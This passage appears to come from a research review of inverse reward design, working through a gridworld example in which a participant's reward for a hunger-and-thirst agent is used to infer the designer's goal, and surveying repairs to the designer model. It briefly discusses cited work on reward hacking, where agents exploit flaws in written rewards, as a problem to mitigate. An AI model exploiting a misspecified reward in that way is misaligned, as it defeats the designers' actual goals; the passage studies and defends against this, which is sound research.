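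| Behaviour | Share of steps not hungry | Share of steps not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water, either layout | 0 | 0.91 |
| Goes back and forth, food 3 steps away | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Goes back and forth, food 9 steps away | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Under P23's reward, the best policy is to go back and forth when the food is three steps away and to stay at the water when it is nine steps away. We also assume that half of the candidate rewards lead to each behaviour and that β is 10 on this scale.

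With the near layout as the test environment, a designer who wants the agent not to be hungry has a 0.995 probability of choosing a reward that makes it go back and forth, since exp(5.3) is far larger than exp(0). A designer who wants it not to be thirsty has a 0.14 probability of choosing such a reward, because staying at the water serves that goal better. The posterior for "not hungry" is 0.995/(0.995 + 0.14), or 87%.

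In the far layout, the same reward keeps the agent at the water. The two probabilities become 0.09 and 0.96, and the posterior for "not hungry" falls to 9%.

| Designer's test environment | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 3 steps away | 58% | 76% | 87% |
| Food 9 steps away | 43% | 23% | 9% |

The table gives the probability that the goal was "not hungry", P23's actual task. Assuming a more competent designer makes the model's inference more confident, even when it is wrong. For a single reward meant to cover several environments, Ratner and colleagues multiply the likelihoods. Doing this for both layouts at β = 10 gives 41%, so the reward provides the program with almost no information about the goal.

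The normalising term, Z, matters as much as the layout. Without it, the probability of "not hungry" in the near layout is only 12%, because an agent that goes back and forth is free of thirst more often than of hunger. The candidate set matters less here. If nine in ten candidates, rather than half, lead to one behaviour, the probability ranges from 63% to 98% in the near layout and from 2% to 33% in the far one.

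P23's reward gives half a point for meeting either need, so swapping hunger and thirst leaves its four numbers unchanged. All of the evidence in this example for one goal over the other therefore comes from the environment.

Whether the error shows in the agent's behaviour depends on how the agent plans. Suppose the program has assumed the far layout, and the agent must act there. If the agent maximises its average score over the posterior, it stays at the water. If it plans for the worse of the two goals, it goes for food, since staying scores 0 when the goal is "not hungry" and the trip scores at least 0.23 under either goal. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the results of worst-case planning depend on what the scores are measured against. The reference that did best in their comparison was the behaviour the written reward produces in the test environment. Measured against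 that, staying scores 0 under both goals and the trip scores -0.33 if the goal is "not thirsty", so the agent stays at the water.

### Repairing the designer model

The most direct repair is to replace the perfect planner with the learner that the designer used. *RDA* (2026), which describes a program that designs rewards, already defines the design problem this way, with the learning algorithm as an explicit part:

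R* ∈ argmax S(L(E, R), I)

L(E, R) is the policy that algorithm L learns in environment E with reward R, and S scores how well it follows the instruction I. Inverse reward design would need the same L inside V. The formula allows this, but it takes a lot of computation. At the speed of Booth and colleagues' neural-network agents, a thousand candidate rewards would take about five days for a single environment, and training one agent per reward gives results too noisy to rely on. He and Dragan call the simple version of this intractable and leave an efficient one as an open question. Using L would also require a record of the algorithm, its settings and the length of training, which papers often leave out.

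Separating shaping terms from task terms is easier for the designer than for someone inferring the split afterwards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a description of the task, breaks it into fundamental objectives, finds measurable outcomes that capture them, and picks a small set of those outcomes as reward terms. It then fits the weights by asking for preferences. This process leaves a record of which terms stand for ends. Inferring the split afterwards is much less promising. Auditors tried it by hand on the driving papers and could not decide in two of 19 cases, and the example of the prize shows that a small leftover hint can do as much harm as a large one.

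Learning from preferences does not remove the problem by itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps partly by what they expect to follow, a standard learning method treats the expected future as reward. A designer may prefer a clip of the agent drinking to one of it wandering only because they expect the agent to eat afterwards. Comparing whole runs avoids much of this error.

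A third change would mix in a designer who rates situations one by one:

P(written | true, M) = m × P_myopic(written | true) + (1 − m) × P_IRD(written | true, M)

P_IRD is the original likelihood, and m is the share of designers who work myopically. The myopic part doesn't depend on M, since such a designer doesn't consider how the agent moves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a somewhat similar setup, in which the designer gives the agent an approximate reward and leaves it to learn about the environment.

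For P23, the myopic part is the same under both goals because hunger and thirst are symmetric. If m is a half and a myopic designer is ten times as likely to write this reward as an average candidate, the posterior for "not hungry" is 54% with the near layout and 46% with the far one, so the program no longer draws a confident conclusion from a guess about the layout.

The same mixture could lead to a wrong inference about P25, who rated freedom from thirst above freedom from hunger and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. If designers are modeled as rating situations by the goal alone, this is evidence that the goal is "not thirsty". But P25 may have rated relief from thirst highly because the agent needs it in order to eat, so a realistic model of a myopic designer would have to include rating situations partly by their usefulness.

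Fitting such a model requires reward functions written by many people whose goals the researchers know. The 30 participants in the gridworld are a start, but one task with four numbers cannot show whether m is similar in other tasks. Booth and colleagues recommended in 2023 that researchers study designers' systematic errors and build them into inverse reward design. Nobody seems to have published a model fitted in this way.

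Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, come closest to using what is known about designers' errors. They argue that many exploits arise because people misjudge how small rewards add up, which makes the written reward too high in some cases. Their method adds a learned correction to the written reward. It learns the correction from preferences between runs of the trained agent and runs of a reference policy, such as an older controller. The method discourages any correction where the written reward already agrees with a preference. Where they disagree, it favors lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one.

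This method would suit P23's mistake, since lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0 is enough to make the agent go for food in the hard layout. On the flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. But the preferences were simulated, and the study tested the idea about designers' errors only on errors that researchers had constructed.

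### Using the trail of rejected rewards

He and Dragan made the most developed use of a designer's history. In their method each revised reward is a new observation, and the program updates its belief about the goal after every one:

P_new(true) ∝ P_old(true) × P(written | true, M)

M can be the newest environment alone or all the environments so far. If the designer adds a feature, the program reinterprets every earlier reward with that feature included. This suits designers who notice only later that they left something out. The trial with robotics experts gives some evidence that the method helps, although part of the benefit comes from how it chooses new environments.

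Their update treats revisions as independent of each other given the goal, but a designer usually changes one or two numbers and keeps the rest. Five similar rewards therefore count as five pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. Booth and colleagues note a similar dependence between successive choices of learner, since someone who has just tested a reward with one algorithm will probably test it next with the same algorithm and different settings.

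The update also leaves out the rejection itself. If P23 had changed the reward after watching a trained agent stay at the water, the decision to change it would be stronger evidence about the goal than the new numbers. If designers change a reward nine times in ten when the agent fails at their goal, and one time in ten when it succeeds, a single rejected water-sitting agent multiplies the odds of "not hungry" by nine. In the far-layout calculation, that would raise the probability from 9% to 47%, and a second rejection would raise it to 89%.

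*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how an observer can estimate the true reward from the actions of someone who is still finding out what brings reward and makes many poor choices. A designer working by trial and error is in much the same position as that learner, but the paper models a person acting in an environment, not one editing a reward.

The data for this repair would be the easiest to collect. A log would need to record each version of the reward, the learner and environment used with it, what the designer observed about the agent, and whether they then changed the reward. Much of this already exists in version histories and training records. The reason for a change is harder to recover, but it matters, since many designers change a reward because the agent has stopped improving, which may be evidence about the learner more than about the goal.

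### Doing without a designer model

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) avoids most of these questions. It assumes only that the true reward has at least a certain correlation with the written one, and trains the agent to do well under the worst reward that meets this condition. Across many levels of correlation, it did better on average, and more consistently, than an earlier method, ORPO. But someone must supply the minimum correlation, and a low value allows many different goals. If the four situations are equally common, P23's reward has a correlation of 0.71 with both "not hungry" and "not thirsty".

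Another approach is to ask the designer. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the written reward and the designer's beliefs about the environment to list the states that the designer might want the agent to visit or avoid. When the list leaves no workable policy, their program asks about particular states. On small grids it needed between one and 14 questions on average and never violated an expectation, while a modified form of inverse reward design violated between one and six. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the modified form replaced its posterior with a fixed reward built from the same lists. The test also used a program with access to the correct answers in place of a human designer. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which users leave subgoals unstated because they understand the task differently from the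 agent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected follow-up questions to be the key to using their posterior well. It would be enough to ask P23 whether an agent that stays at the water and never eats would count as a success.
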